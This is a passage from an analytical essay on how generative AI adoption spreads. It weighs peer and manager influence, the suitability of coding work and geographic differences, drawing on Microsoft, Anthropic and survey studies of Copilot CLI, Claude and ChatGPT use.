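Because trying a tool once takes little commitment, the researchers also examined retention, which they defined as using Copilot CLI on at least five of the 14 days beginning with the first use. The same measures of exposure predicted retention, but mostly less strongly. A high share of users under the skip-level manager was associated with 66% higher odds of retention, compared with 216% higher odds of first use. Having a manager who used the tool was associated with 22% higher odds of retention, compared with 82% for first use. If 40% of unexposed adopters stayed with the tool, again an invented figure, these odds would imply retention rates of 53% and 45%, respectively, for exposed adopters.

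Reviewers were the exception, since their association with retention was about as large as with first use. The skip-level group was therefore a much better predictor of who would try the agent, but had little or no advantage in predicting who would keep using it. General encouragement from management may get people to open a new tool, while colleagues who work on the same code may help them find uses for it, but the study did not test this directly.

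If AI use follows the pattern of the doctors' slow-acting drug, contacts should matter more for its depth than for its breadth. The weaker results for retention seem to show the opposite, but the comparison is misleading because only people who had already adopted could be retained. An engineer who tries an agent when nobody around her has done so is probably unusually keen, and keen people persist. Someone who tries it because the whole department is talking about it may be less interested. This difference would raise retention among isolated adopters and hide some of the help that others got from their colleagues. Five days of use in a fortnight is also a modest standard of depth, and it does not measure whether an engineer gives the agent difficult work.

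Engineers who had already used Copilot in their editor had higher odds of trying the agent but 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the odds of continuing were lower because these engineers had a familiar assistant to return to.

### Whether the likeliest adopters gained the most

The main alternative to any social explanation is that early adopters have more to gain. A separate part of the Microsoft study, which covers both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, allows a rough check of this. It measures output by merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have approved and added.

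The researchers took engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and predicted their output without it from the output of engineers who never used one. From then until the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval, 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain had not clearly faded by March and April. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the launch had been in October 2025, they found no gain, as expected. Engineers still chose whether to use the agents, which could bias the estimate. The estimate also measures activity more than value, because a merged pull request may be trivial.

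Across seniority levels, the engineers who gained most were not the quickest to try the tool, although they should have been if expected gains drove adoption. Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level ones, but among those who used an agent, output rose more for juniors. Engineers one grade above the middle had about 22% higher odds of trying it. Survey respondents thought experienced developers were better able to divide up work for an agent and check the results, so seniors may have expected to gain more, or gained in ways that pull requests do not capture. Newcomers fit the expected-gains explanation better. Engineers in their first year were slightly more likely to try the agent and had the largest increase in output, though some of that increase probably came from settling into a new job.

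This is only a mild objection to the benefit explanation because it concerns differences by rank. Differences between kinds of programming may matter most, and the study did not measure them.

### Licences assigned by lottery

The association with colleagues was much weaker in an earlier experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises meetings and drafts emails and documents inside Microsoft's office software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences and agreed to distribute at least 50 of them by lottery among workers recruited for the experiment.

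The lottery randomized which workers received a licence, but not the share of a worker's coworkers who had one, because firms had other licences to distribute and the recruits were not spread evenly across teams. The researchers therefore make no causal claim about coworkers, and instead report how well various facts about the licence-holders predict the share of weeks in which each used Copilot.

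Having close coworkers with Copilot licences predicted very little about a worker's own use of Copilot. The researchers identified close coworkers from emails, meetings and shared documents. After adjusting for how people worked before the experiment, they estimated a coefficient of 0.030 (standard error 0.040) on the share of a worker's close coworkers who had licences. At face value, a worker whose close coworkers all had licences would use Copilot in three more weeks out of every hundred than one whose coworkers had none. The 95% interval runs from about five fewer weeks to 11 more, so the estimate is compatible with no association.

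Comparing workers within the same firm gives a larger and more precise coefficient, 0.055 with a standard error of 0.021. The 95% confidence interval is roughly one to ten extra weeks of use in a hundred for a worker whose close coworkers all have licences, compared with one whose coworkers have none. But hardly anyone had a fully licensed team. The median worker had one close coworker with a licence, or 11.9% of the team. Going from none to 11.9% raises predicted use by only 0.65 percentage points, while workers on average used the tool in 41% of weeks.

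The firm mattered far more than the share of coworkers with licences. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm alone explained 25.6% of the variation between individuals. Workers' habits before the experiment explained 11.8%, and adding the share of coworkers with licences raised this only to 11.9%. The researchers suspect that training and management account for many of the differences between firms, but they had no data on either. If so, that would fit the suspicion that managers explain some of what looks like peer influence among Microsoft's engineers.

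The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Some coworkers with a licence may not have used Copilot, and if coworkers used it as often as the average participant, only about 5% of the median worker's team would have been using it in a typical week. Over 90% of the workers who won a licence tried Copilot at least once, so peers could have had little influence on first use. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often people used a tool their employer had already given them, while the engineers' study measures the decision to try one. Licences do have an advantage as a measure because the firm hands them out, whereas colleagues' actual use reflects their own tastes, which an engineer may share.

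Dillon and colleagues also tested whether a licence changed people's work more when more of their coworkers had one too. They split workers at the median share of licensed coworkers and compared lottery winners with losers in each half. Winning a licence reduced time spent on email by 1.43 hours a week in the half with more licensed coworkers and by 1.16 hours in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even in the half with more licensed coworkers, only 37% of coworkers had access on average, so the experiment could not test what happens when a whole team adopts together.

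One finding hints that colleagues' use of Copilot might matter. In firms where few people used it, those who did relied heavily on its email features, whereas in firms with high use, a larger share also used it in video meetings. The researchers think the meeting features may be more useful when several people use them. This would be a network externality, as with email, which is more useful when your friends have it too. It would lead colleagues to adopt Copilot together even if none of them taught the others anything.

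### Parents who fear that their children will fall behind

Strangers may also influence whether people adopt AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a premium AI model for their child's schoolwork. The main experiment, in spring 2025, included 993 American parents. Each parent gave a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI.

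The researchers selected one participant in a hundred and drew a random sum of money for each. Those who had named a price above that sum would get the subscription, worth $60, and those who had named a lower price would get the money. Exaggerating might leave a parent with a subscription she valued less than the cash, so she does best by naming her true price.

On average, parents offered $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers who used AI (95% interval: $1.67 to $2.00). Their offers rose by more than 60% between the lowest and highest scenarios, or about $11 according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), which announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

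Despite that precision, the experiment has some weaknesses. Every parent priced every scenario, so the experiment did not randomly assign people to high or low exposure. Parents who filled in four boxes labeled with rising percentages may have felt that their prices should rise too. The researchers had promised to apply the scenario closest to the actual share in the parent's state, but that share was above 70% in every region in their data except South Dakota. Almost nobody's answer for the 20% scenario could therefore have counted, although parents did not know this and thought all four scenarios reasonably likely. About half of those who tried the comprehension question failed it and could not continue, so the sample may be more attentive than parents in general.

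The researchers also tried to learn why parents responded to other teenagers' use. If parents take that use as a sign that AI is good, learning that more teenagers use it should improve their opinion of the product and weaken their support for banning it in schools. In a later experiment, 674 parents learned, truthfully, that about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in a survey sample from their state used AI. Those who saw the higher figure rated the product 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to support a ban, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The message moved parents' estimates of teenage use by only 15 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on their opinions. It also did not measure what parents would pay for the product.

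Stronger evidence of pressure comes from a warning given to a randomly chosen half of the parents in the main experiment. It described a trial in which students with unrestricted access to a chatbot later scored almost 20% lower on a test taken without it. The warning made parents much more pessimistic about the effect on their children's skills and raised support for a ban from 44% to 57%. But it reduced the price they would pay by only 36 cents on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. When asked why they let their children use something they would like to ban, about a fifth mentioned keeping up with other children. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each family does what is best for itself but all of them end up with an outcome they would rather avoid.

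Facebook users who bought the same phone as a friend seem mostly to have learned from that friend. The parents seem to have learned little about AI from other families' use but to have wanted it anyway. This kind of pressure does not depend on friendship, since parents can also worry about what strangers' children do. It may speed up adoption without making anyone better at using AI.

People's own behaviour may also shape what they believe about others. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an American liberal arts college, 474 students estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Groups that used AI more gave higher estimates. These students may have adopted AI because they saw others using it, or they may have assumed that others were like themselves, and the survey cannot show which.

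Social pressure can also discourage adoption. Murphy-Hill and colleagues advise companies to make coworkers' use of agents visible, but *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) treats workers' concern for their image as an obstacle to using AI. If workers think relying on AI makes them look lazy or unskilled, greater visibility could make them less willing to use it.

### Colleagues are not developers

All of these studies measure peer exposure or something close to it, not ties to AI developers, which were the subject of Amodei's remark. The engineers' reviewers, the office workers' coworkers with licenses and the other teenagers in a parent's state are users or potential users, and few if any of them build the product being studied.

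Microsoft could use records it already has to test whether ties to a tool's developers affect adoption. Some of its engineers presumably exchange code reviews with the GitHub staff who build Copilot CLI, or used to work with them. Microsoft could compare these engineers with others who have no such ties but whose colleagues use the tool just as much. The comparison would help separate the influence of developers from that of peers, since a department might have many users partly because a former colleague at GitHub told several people there about the product.

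Microsoft's own tie to the developer gave its engineers early access to Copilot CLI, through a preview programme, before GitHub released it for general use on 25 February 2026. Everyone in the adoption analysis had the same early access, so it cannot explain why some of them tried the tool before others.

Closeness to a developer may also affect how well a product suits its users. Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, output was 24.9% higher in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without it, compared with 11.4% for Claude Code. This surprised the researchers, because programmers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for such work. They suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks, or that Microsoft's ownership of GitHub helped shape Copilot CLI to suit the way Microsoft works. The second explanation resembles Amodei's account of Claude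 Code, which Anthropic first built for its own programmers.

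## Why programmers took up AI before other workers

Microsoft's study covers only software engineers, so it cannot explain why programmers took up AI before lawyers or nurses. Answering that requires comparing occupations, and programming differs from other work in several ways that might speed adoption even among people who have never met an AI developer.

### How large the lead is

Programmers are much more likely to use AI than the average worker, but a few other professions use it just as widely. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Over the four waves, 81% of computer programmers and 79% of software developers used generative AI at work, compared with 45% of all workers in May 2026. About 80% of personal financial advisers, public relations specialists and chief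 executives also used it at work.

The lead is clearer in how often people use AI. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. By early 2026, about 60% of those in technology and mathematics used AI several times a week, compared with around 45% in finance and consulting, 15% in hospitality and just over 27% overall.

Programmers are furthest ahead on Claude. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that people in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of the regular users it surveyed. They hold only 4% of American jobs. Wider adoption explains little of this. If 80% of these workers use AI, against 45% of all workers, their expected share of users is

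0.04 × 0.80 / 0.45 ≈ 7%

Gallup's figures for frequent use raise this only to about 9%. Much of the rest probably reflects a preference for Claude, which Anthropic has aimed at coding. Bick and colleagues report that editing text is the largest category of task in OpenAI's ChatGPT data, at 15% of messages.

Coding's share of Claude use is harder to follow over time. It was 36% in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), and Anthropic (2026) put computing tasks at 35% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026. Code and technical work made up only about a sixth of the output in the June edition, but that edition classifies outputs instead of tasks and covers only the chatbot and Cowork, an agent for office work. Programmers had been moving to Claude Code, so coding can shrink as a share of chats while programmers hand more coding to AI.

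### Why code suits AI

Some of the possible reasons for this lead have nothing to do with whom programmers know. Their work is already text on a screen, so a model can read nearly all of it, whereas much of a nurse's work is never recorded on a computer. Programmers have also published enormous amounts of code and discussions of its bugs, which AI companies use to train their models. Many programmers can install a new tool themselves in minutes, while a bank teller works on a machine that somebody else controls.

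Programmers can also check much of their work automatically, by running tests. To see why this matters, suppose that a model does a task correctly with probability p, which saves the worker s minutes. Checking the result takes v minutes and catches a mistake with probability d. A caught mistake leaves the worker to do the task by hand, but one that slips through costs L minutes. Then

expected saving = ps − v − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

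The table applies this to a programmer and a lawyer, with invented numbers.

| | Code with tests | Clause in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved if correct (s) | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time to check (v) | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chance of catching a mistake (d) | 95% | 70% |
| Cost of a missed mistake (L) | 300 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| Expected saving if p = 80% | 40 minutes | −162 minutes |
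| Expected saving if p = 98% | 54 minutes | 11 minutes |

A model that is right 80% of the time saves the programmer 40 minutes but adds almost three hours to the lawyer's work. At 98%, it saves both of them time. The programmer would therefore adopt it first, and the lawyer would follow once the models improved. Automatic checks also help AI developers improve the models, because developers can have a model attempt a programming problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. As a result, accuracy on code may rise sooner than accuracy on contracts.

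### Tools that developers built for themselves

When AI developers build tools for themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, other programmers benefit because they do similar work. People who build AI write software, so they quickly notice when a coding tool is bad and know how to improve it. They know less about what would help on a hospital ward, where few of them have worked. Programmers who don't know any AI developers benefit as much as those who do, so this advantage is separate from personal ties. It is also separate from how well code suits AI, since accountants might have had the first good agents if accountants had built them.

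Public code gives some evidence on whether makers of coding agents use them more than other programmers do. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for files that coding agents leave behind. They found such files in 12% of all the projects they examined, 17% of those belonging to twenty top organisations, 26% of Microsoft's 938 projects, and 11% of the 73 projects from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Microsoft sells a leading coding agent, so its programmers may find that the agent suits their work, or they may have free access and a boss who wants them to use it. These figures are out of date, as Anthropic reported in a 2026 study of Claude Code that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

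Programmers also seem to have taken up AI first in countries with few AI developers. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that coding tended to make up a larger share of Claude use in countries where adoption was low, while people in leading countries used it for a wider range of things. If personal ties to AI developers were the main reason for programmers' lead, one might expect a smaller lead in low-adoption countries. Online ties could still matter, since programmers in Jakarta and San Francisco can follow the same people. But the suitability of code for AI and AI developers' habit of building for themselves both explain the pattern without any such ties.

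### Whether likely benefit predicts adoption

If people adopt AI because it suits their work, measures of that fit should predict who uses it. Economists have built several such measures, called exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Bick and colleagues compared six of them with actual use. The best explained 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and the best score for individual tasks explained 44% of the variation across tasks, but others explained almost nothing.

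Workers in computing occupations use AI more than their exposure implies. Using one of the better exposure scores, the researchers predicted adoption of 57% among information security analysts and network administrators, but the actual rates were 85% and 82%. This difference is weak evidence for the influence of developer ties, because adoption also exceeded predictions by 27 percentage points among chief executives and 32 among special education teachers, few of whom build software. Part of the excess also comes from the method, because the predictions follow a straight line that appears to reach only 61% for the most exposed occupations, so any occupation with very high adoption must exceed its prediction. Some other unexpectedly high rates may be due to chance, because the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With a sample that small, an observed rate of 60%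 has a standard error of 11 points, so the 61% adoption rate among construction equipment operators is weak evidence for any theory.

European workers show a similar relationship. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. Adoption rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly 25% in the most exposed. Workers with one standard deviation more exposure were 10 percentage points more likely to use AI. Controlling for education, computer use, employer and industry reduced the gap to 5 points, so these factors accounted for about half of it. Exposure predicted use more strongly among graduates, people who did abstract work and employees with a say in how their organisation ran.

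Occupational data cannot rule out the possibility that exposed workers simply know more AI users. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) came closer to measuring benefit on its own by studying web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They used language models to judge how far a chatbot could replace what people did on each website, then calculated how much of each household's 2021 browsing went to sites that a chatbot could largely replace. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so using it could not have affected this measure.

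A household one standard deviation higher on the measure of potential gain was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. Social influence may explain part of this modest difference, since a household that read programming forums in 2021 would probably score high and also know programmers. Adoption also led people to spend more time on leisure sites and no less on productive ones. The researchers inferred from this that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive tasks online, but that inference depends on their model of how households divide their time.

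Richer and younger households also adopted faster, and both gaps widened through 2024. The price of a subscription can't fully explain these gaps, because ChatGPT had a free version throughout. However, the data exclude phones, and some poorer or younger households may have used ChatGPT only on a phone.

### Differences between people who do the same work

Even a perfect measure of how much each occupation benefits from AI would miss most of the differences between individuals. In the American survey, detailed occupation explained less than 18% of the variation in whether a worker used AI. The task explained 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for that task, and the figure rose to 44% when Bick and colleagues also accounted for who the worker was. So some people use AI for many things, while others with the same tasks hardly use it. Age, sex, race and education explained very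 little of these differences. Contacts might explain some of them, as might skill, curiosity or a helpful manager, but the survey had no data on contacts.

The study did have data on experience. To estimate how AI use spreads within one person's job, the researchers calculated how often other people used AI for each worker's other tasks. They found that a 10-point rise in use on those other tasks raised the worker's use on a given task by 5 to 7 points. The estimate assumes that, within the same broad occupation, AI enthusiasts do not choose jobs with more AI-friendly tasks, which some surely do. If it is roughly right, it helps explain why programmers use AI so much. Code gives them an obvious reason to learn how to use a model, which they can then use for emails and reports, while an office worker without an obvious first use may never start.

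The freedom to install tools appears to matter less for chatbots than for coding agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US Census Bureau survey of firms from November 2025 to January 2026. In the survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting, while 23% had workers who used it for their own tasks. In at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it for any function, and the reverse also happened. Workers in many occupations can evidently start using AI by themselves, so programmers' ability to do so gives them less of an advantage than it first appears. Programmers may be the heaviest users, but firms do not always start with programmers' departments. Among firms that had adopted AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 41% in information technology.

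Management matters too. In Makridis's data, employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week than those who did not think so, after controlling for demographics. People who already use AI may be more likely to notice a strategy, so some of this association could run the other way.

### Programmers elsewhere and scientists who code

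Comparing people who write the same kind of code removes many differences between occupations. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and applied it to public code on GitHub. At the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30% of new functions from programmers in the United States, 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China.

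Rates of AI use differed considerably between countries even for equally checkable code in the same language, so the nature of the work cannot be the only cause. Ties to American developers may be one reason, but so may regulation and sanctions. The Chinese figure is also less reliable because many Chinese programmers use a different site. India's rate rose quickly, almost to the French level, which suggests that much of the difference was a delay in adoption. Use in the United States also jumped soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A better product that reaches everybody at once would produce such jumps even if adoption did not spread from person to person.

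Programmers new to GitHub used AI for 41% of their functions, compared with 28% among the most experienced. But in the version of the study published in *Science* in 2026, productivity rose more for experienced users, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. As with seniority at Microsoft, the group that used AI most was not the group that gained most. Beginners may still expect larger productivity gains than they get, or enjoy the help even when it adds little to their output.

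Scientists who code are another comparison group, because they can run their programs as easily as other programmers can, but many have little training in software. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, questioned 868 of them in summer 2025. Students and inexperienced programmers used AI most, and respondents overwhelmingly preferred general chatbots such as ChatGPT to tools made for developers. This fits the idea that AI developers make coding tools that suit people who work as they do. Scientists who seldom tested or reviewed their code also tended to report larger gains in productivity. This is some evidence against the theory that people adopt AI for code because tests make it safe, though even an untested program gives some feedback when it crashes. The researchers recruited largely through mailing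 lists and online groups for scientific programmers, so their respondents may know more about software than most scientists.

Few scientists had taken up coding agents by early 2026. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, a summary of a study by Yang, reports that 331 of 15,933 scientists active on GitHub, or 2.1%, had published code carrying Claude Code's signature by February. The count misses private code and other agents. Even so, having code to write was clearly not enough to make most of these scientists visible users of Claude Code.

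Social scientists who analyse data differ in their use of AI coding agents, and their tasks do not easily explain why. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 of them in early 2026. Economists used coding agents the most, at 39%, and men used them more than twice as often as women in the same discipline and at the same career stage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. General AI use was fairly even across the groups. The gap could come from differences in contacts or in familiarity with programmers' tools. Daniotti and colleagues found no gap between men and women on GitHub, where everyone already knows how to use such tools, which slightly favours the second explanation.

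One study compares tasks within a single profession, so differences between professions in friends and income don't affect the comparison. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported that data analysis took up an estimated 28% of researchers' time, but 34% of their Claude sessions and 48% of their Claude Code sessions. Surveyed scientists rated developing ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. They seem to use AI more where it works well than where they most need help, which supports the task-based explanations.

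Amodei's own comparison, between programmers at start-ups and those at large companies, still lacks good data. Bonney and colleagues found that AI use was highest among very large firms, with 50% to 60% of those in information, professional services and finance using it. This does not refute him, because a few enthusiastic departments are enough to make a company of 50,000 people count as an adopter, and most small firms are not technology start-ups. A fair test would compare how much programmers of similar skill use agents in new and old firms.

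### Law, medicine and finance

The explanations disagree more about other professions than about programming.

| Explanation | Law | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to developers | Slow, except among people who know AI staff | The same | The same |
| Automatic checking | Slow, since no test can certify an argument | Slow, since results take time | Faster where figures must add up |
| Text on a screen and plentiful training data | Fast | Fast for paperwork, slow at the bedside | Fast |
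| Freedom to choose tools | Fast in small practices | Slow in hospitals | Fast for advisers, slow for tellers |
| Developers build for themselves | Slow until they build for lawyers | Slow until they build for clinicians | Slow until they build for bankers |

In the American survey, the results for finance best fit the idea that workers adopt AI sooner when they are free to choose their tools. About 80% of personal financial advisers used AI, compared with 18% of bank tellers, well below the 52% predicted from the tellers' exposure score. Banks can forbid tellers to put customers' details into a chatbot, and tellers have less reason to experiment than advisers, who benefit directly from saving time.

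In law, half of the workers who research laws and precedents used AI for it, compared with a predicted 28%. Plentiful public text can explain this, but automatic checking cannot, although a lawyer can at least look up a case that a model cites. In medicine, only 4% of workers who evaluate patients used AI to do it, compared with a predicted 18%. Among those who prepare health documents, 15% used AI for the task, compared with a predicted 28%. The low figure for documents is more informative, because this work is text on a screen. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and fear of liability limit the use of AI.

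High adoption among financial advisers and legal researchers counts against a strong version of the social explanation, in which people socially distant from AI developers must wait to adopt AI. A weaker version could still be true, in which developers help people with more demanding uses, such as having agents manage a legal department's contracts.

Anthropic's own office staff come closest to a test of whether knowing AI developers increases adoption. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that as agents spread through the company, it closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees had so many agents that reading all the agents' output would have taken half the working week. People outside programming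 can therefore use a great deal of AI when they work near its developers. But Anthropic has also reorganised itself around AI and probably hires people who like using it. To isolate the effect of knowing developers, researchers would need to compare Anthropic's contracts staff with those at another software company that has the same agents and is equally keen to use them.

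## Where AI is used: US states, counties and countries

If ties to AI developers speed adoption, AI use should be highest around the San Francisco Bay Area, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, and should fall with distance from it. Distance could mean miles or how few friendships connect a place to the Bay Area. Anthropic and Microsoft both publish figures on where people use AI, and neither set shows a simple decline with miles. Their figures differ on how far ahead California is, mainly because the companies measure different things.

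### Claude use by state

Anthropic published its first figures for states and countries in September 2025. Its measure, the Anthropic AI Usage Index, is

index = (place's share of Claude use) / (place's share of working-age population)

A place's score is its share of Claude use divided by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means its use is proportional to its population. According to the January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, the five American states with the most use had about 50% of the country's Claude use and 38% of its working-age people in November 2025. Together they scored 0.50 / 0.38, or about 1.3. The rest of the country scored 0.50 / 0.62, or about 0.8, so use per working-age person was roughly 60% higher in the five states.

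Anthropic reported that in the first data, from August 2025, the District of Columbia and Utah had the highest scores, at 3.8 each, followed by California at 2.1 and New York and Virginia at 1.6. California's score fits the claim about closeness to developers, and coding was especially common there. But the District of Columbia is across the country from California, and its most distinctive uses of Claude included editing documents and searching for information.

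The index exaggerates Washington, D.C.'s lead. Anthropic locates each conversation by the user's IP address, so a lawyer who lives in Virginia and uses Claude at her desk in Washington counts toward Washington's usage but Virginia's population. Figures for small places are also easy to distort. Anthropic dropped Wyoming from its January analysis because much of the traffic there was abusive.

### Income and technical workers

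Richer places use Claude more per person. Anthropic found that 1% more output per person went with 0.7% more use per person across countries and 1.8% more across US states. But states were widely scattered around the state trend, and income explained less of the variation among them than among countries. Washington, D.C. may also make that trend look steeper than it is, because commuters inflate both its output and its Claude use per resident.

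By January 2026 Anthropic had concluded that the kind of work people do mattered more within the United States. The share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in its index. States also used more Claude if many of their people worked in fields where Claude is popular, such as arts and media, and less if many worked in fields where it is rarely used, such as transport.

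This leaves about a third of the variation for everything else, including distance from San Francisco. Ties to developers could still explain more than a third, because programmers are the people most likely to have such ties. A state with many programmers has both more work that suits AI and more people who know someone at an AI company, and a comparison of 50 states cannot separate the two effects.

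India is a useful case because so many Silicon Valley engineers come from there. It accounted for 5.8% of Claude chatbot use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but Anthropic ranked it 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, which is about what would be expected from its income. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, which all have large software industries, accounted for more than half of India's use. Software made up 45% of Claude use in India, a larger share than in any other country. Any head start India got from its ties to Silicon Valley seems to have stayed largely within the software industry.

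### How fast the states are converging

Between August and November 2025, Claude use became more even across American states. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every state has the same use per head, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. To project this forward, Anthropic assumed that each state's index moves towards 1 by a constant proportion every three months:

index now = (index three months ago)^β

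If β is 1, nothing changes, and the further β is below 1, the faster the states converge. With β = 0.77, a state that starts at 2 falls to 2^0.77, or 1.7, after three months. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope β, which Anthropic could estimate by comparing the two months. The table shows what different values of β mean for a state that starts at 2.

| β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time to close 90% of the gap (in logs) |
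|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (simple estimate) | 1.28 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 2 years |
| 0.89 (corrected for noise) | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 5 years |
| 0.99 (typical of earlier technologies) | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 57 years |

The simple estimate is too optimistic because the index comes from a sample of conversations. A state that scored too high in August by luck will probably score lower in November, even if nobody there has changed their behaviour. To correct for this, Anthropic used only the part of each state's August index that its mix of occupations could predict, since sampling luck does not affect that mix. This gave the slower estimate of 0.89, or 0.86 when larger states were given more weight, though the 0.86 estimate was too imprecise to rule out no convergence. Anthropic's published range was two to five years.

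The index covers Claude's chatbot but not Claude Code, which programmers were moving to in the same period. When a programmer in California stops pasting code into the chatbot and uses Claude Code instead, California's index falls, even though she may be using Claude far more than before. States with many programmers would then appear to lose their lead, and the correction, which relies on the mix of occupations, would not remove this error. Some of the convergence may therefore come from programmers leaving the chatbot for Claude Code.

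The March 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* added three months of data and raised the estimate to between five and nine years. That would still be much faster than the roughly 50 years that Kalyani and colleagues' figures imply for earlier technologies. But Kalyani and colleagues tracked job advertisements across urban areas, while Anthropic tracked the use of only its own chatbot across states, and state averages can become equal even if large gaps remain between cities and rural areas within each state.

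AI use per person did not converge across countries between November 2025 and February 2026. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of the population-adjusted total from 45% to 48%. Three months is too short to tell whether the gap is permanent.

A place that catches up in the number of conversations could still lag in skill. Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task and 4 points after further controls for country, model and purpose. People may learn by practice, which would give those who start early an advantage. Alternatively, early adopters may have been more capable to begin with, and those who got poor results may have left before Anthropic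 took its sample.

### Microsoft's count of AI users

Microsoft counts people instead of conversations, and it includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot. Its measure, AI User Share, estimates what percentage of working-age people used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) gives the basic calculation as

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (scaling factor for mobile use)

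If half of Microsoft's users in a country used AI, 60% of the country's people had a desktop or laptop, and including phone use raised the total by a tenth, the estimated share of people using AI would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.1, or 33%.

In early 2026, AI use in California was only slightly above the national figure of 31.3%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *America's new AI map shows something surprising*, lists the District of Columbia at 40.6%, Maryland at 36.5%, Utah at 35.9%, Texas at 35.4% and California at 34.1%. West Virginia was last at 20.8%. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, said he was surprised that California did not lead, since most of the models come from there.

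Differences within states were larger than differences between them. AI User Share was 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in "micropolitan" counties, which have small towns, and 16.2% in rural counties, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Lavista Ferres said a large gap remained after controlling for age and income. The early internet spread more evenly, since remote workplaces adopted email and web browsing about as readily as similar workplaces in cities. But Microsoft's figures also cover homes, and AI is at an earlier stage.

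The highest shares were in college towns. Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William & Mary, came first with 73.7%, followed by Harrisonburg, Virginia (67.9%), Madison County, Idaho (67.7%), Brazos County, Texas (64.5%) and Story County, Iowa (64.2%), each with a large university. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, the top 15 all have a college, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026).

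None of these leaders is especially near an AI company. Axios' *Higher-ed counties lead Arkansas in AI usage* (2026) reports AI usage of 45.2% in Washington County, home to the University of Arkansas, and 36.3% in neighbouring Benton County, where Walmart has its headquarters. Both are above California's average, although Arkansas as a whole ranks 40th. Amodei's example of a slow adopter was a large enterprise that sells food. Walmart is the largest such enterprise in America, and people who live around its headquarters use AI at an above-average rate, though this doesn't show how much the company itself uses it.

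Several explanations fit the high use of AI in college towns. Students are young, have laptops and do a lot of written work that a chatbot can help with. They also live among other students, so their peer exposure is very high. Lavista Ferres mentioned that Microsoft has data on these towns in summer, when the students leave. If shopkeepers and office workers had picked up AI from the students, summer use should remain higher than in similar towns without a college. If summer use fell to the same level as in those towns, the students alone would account for the high shares.

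### Large cities and the Bay Area

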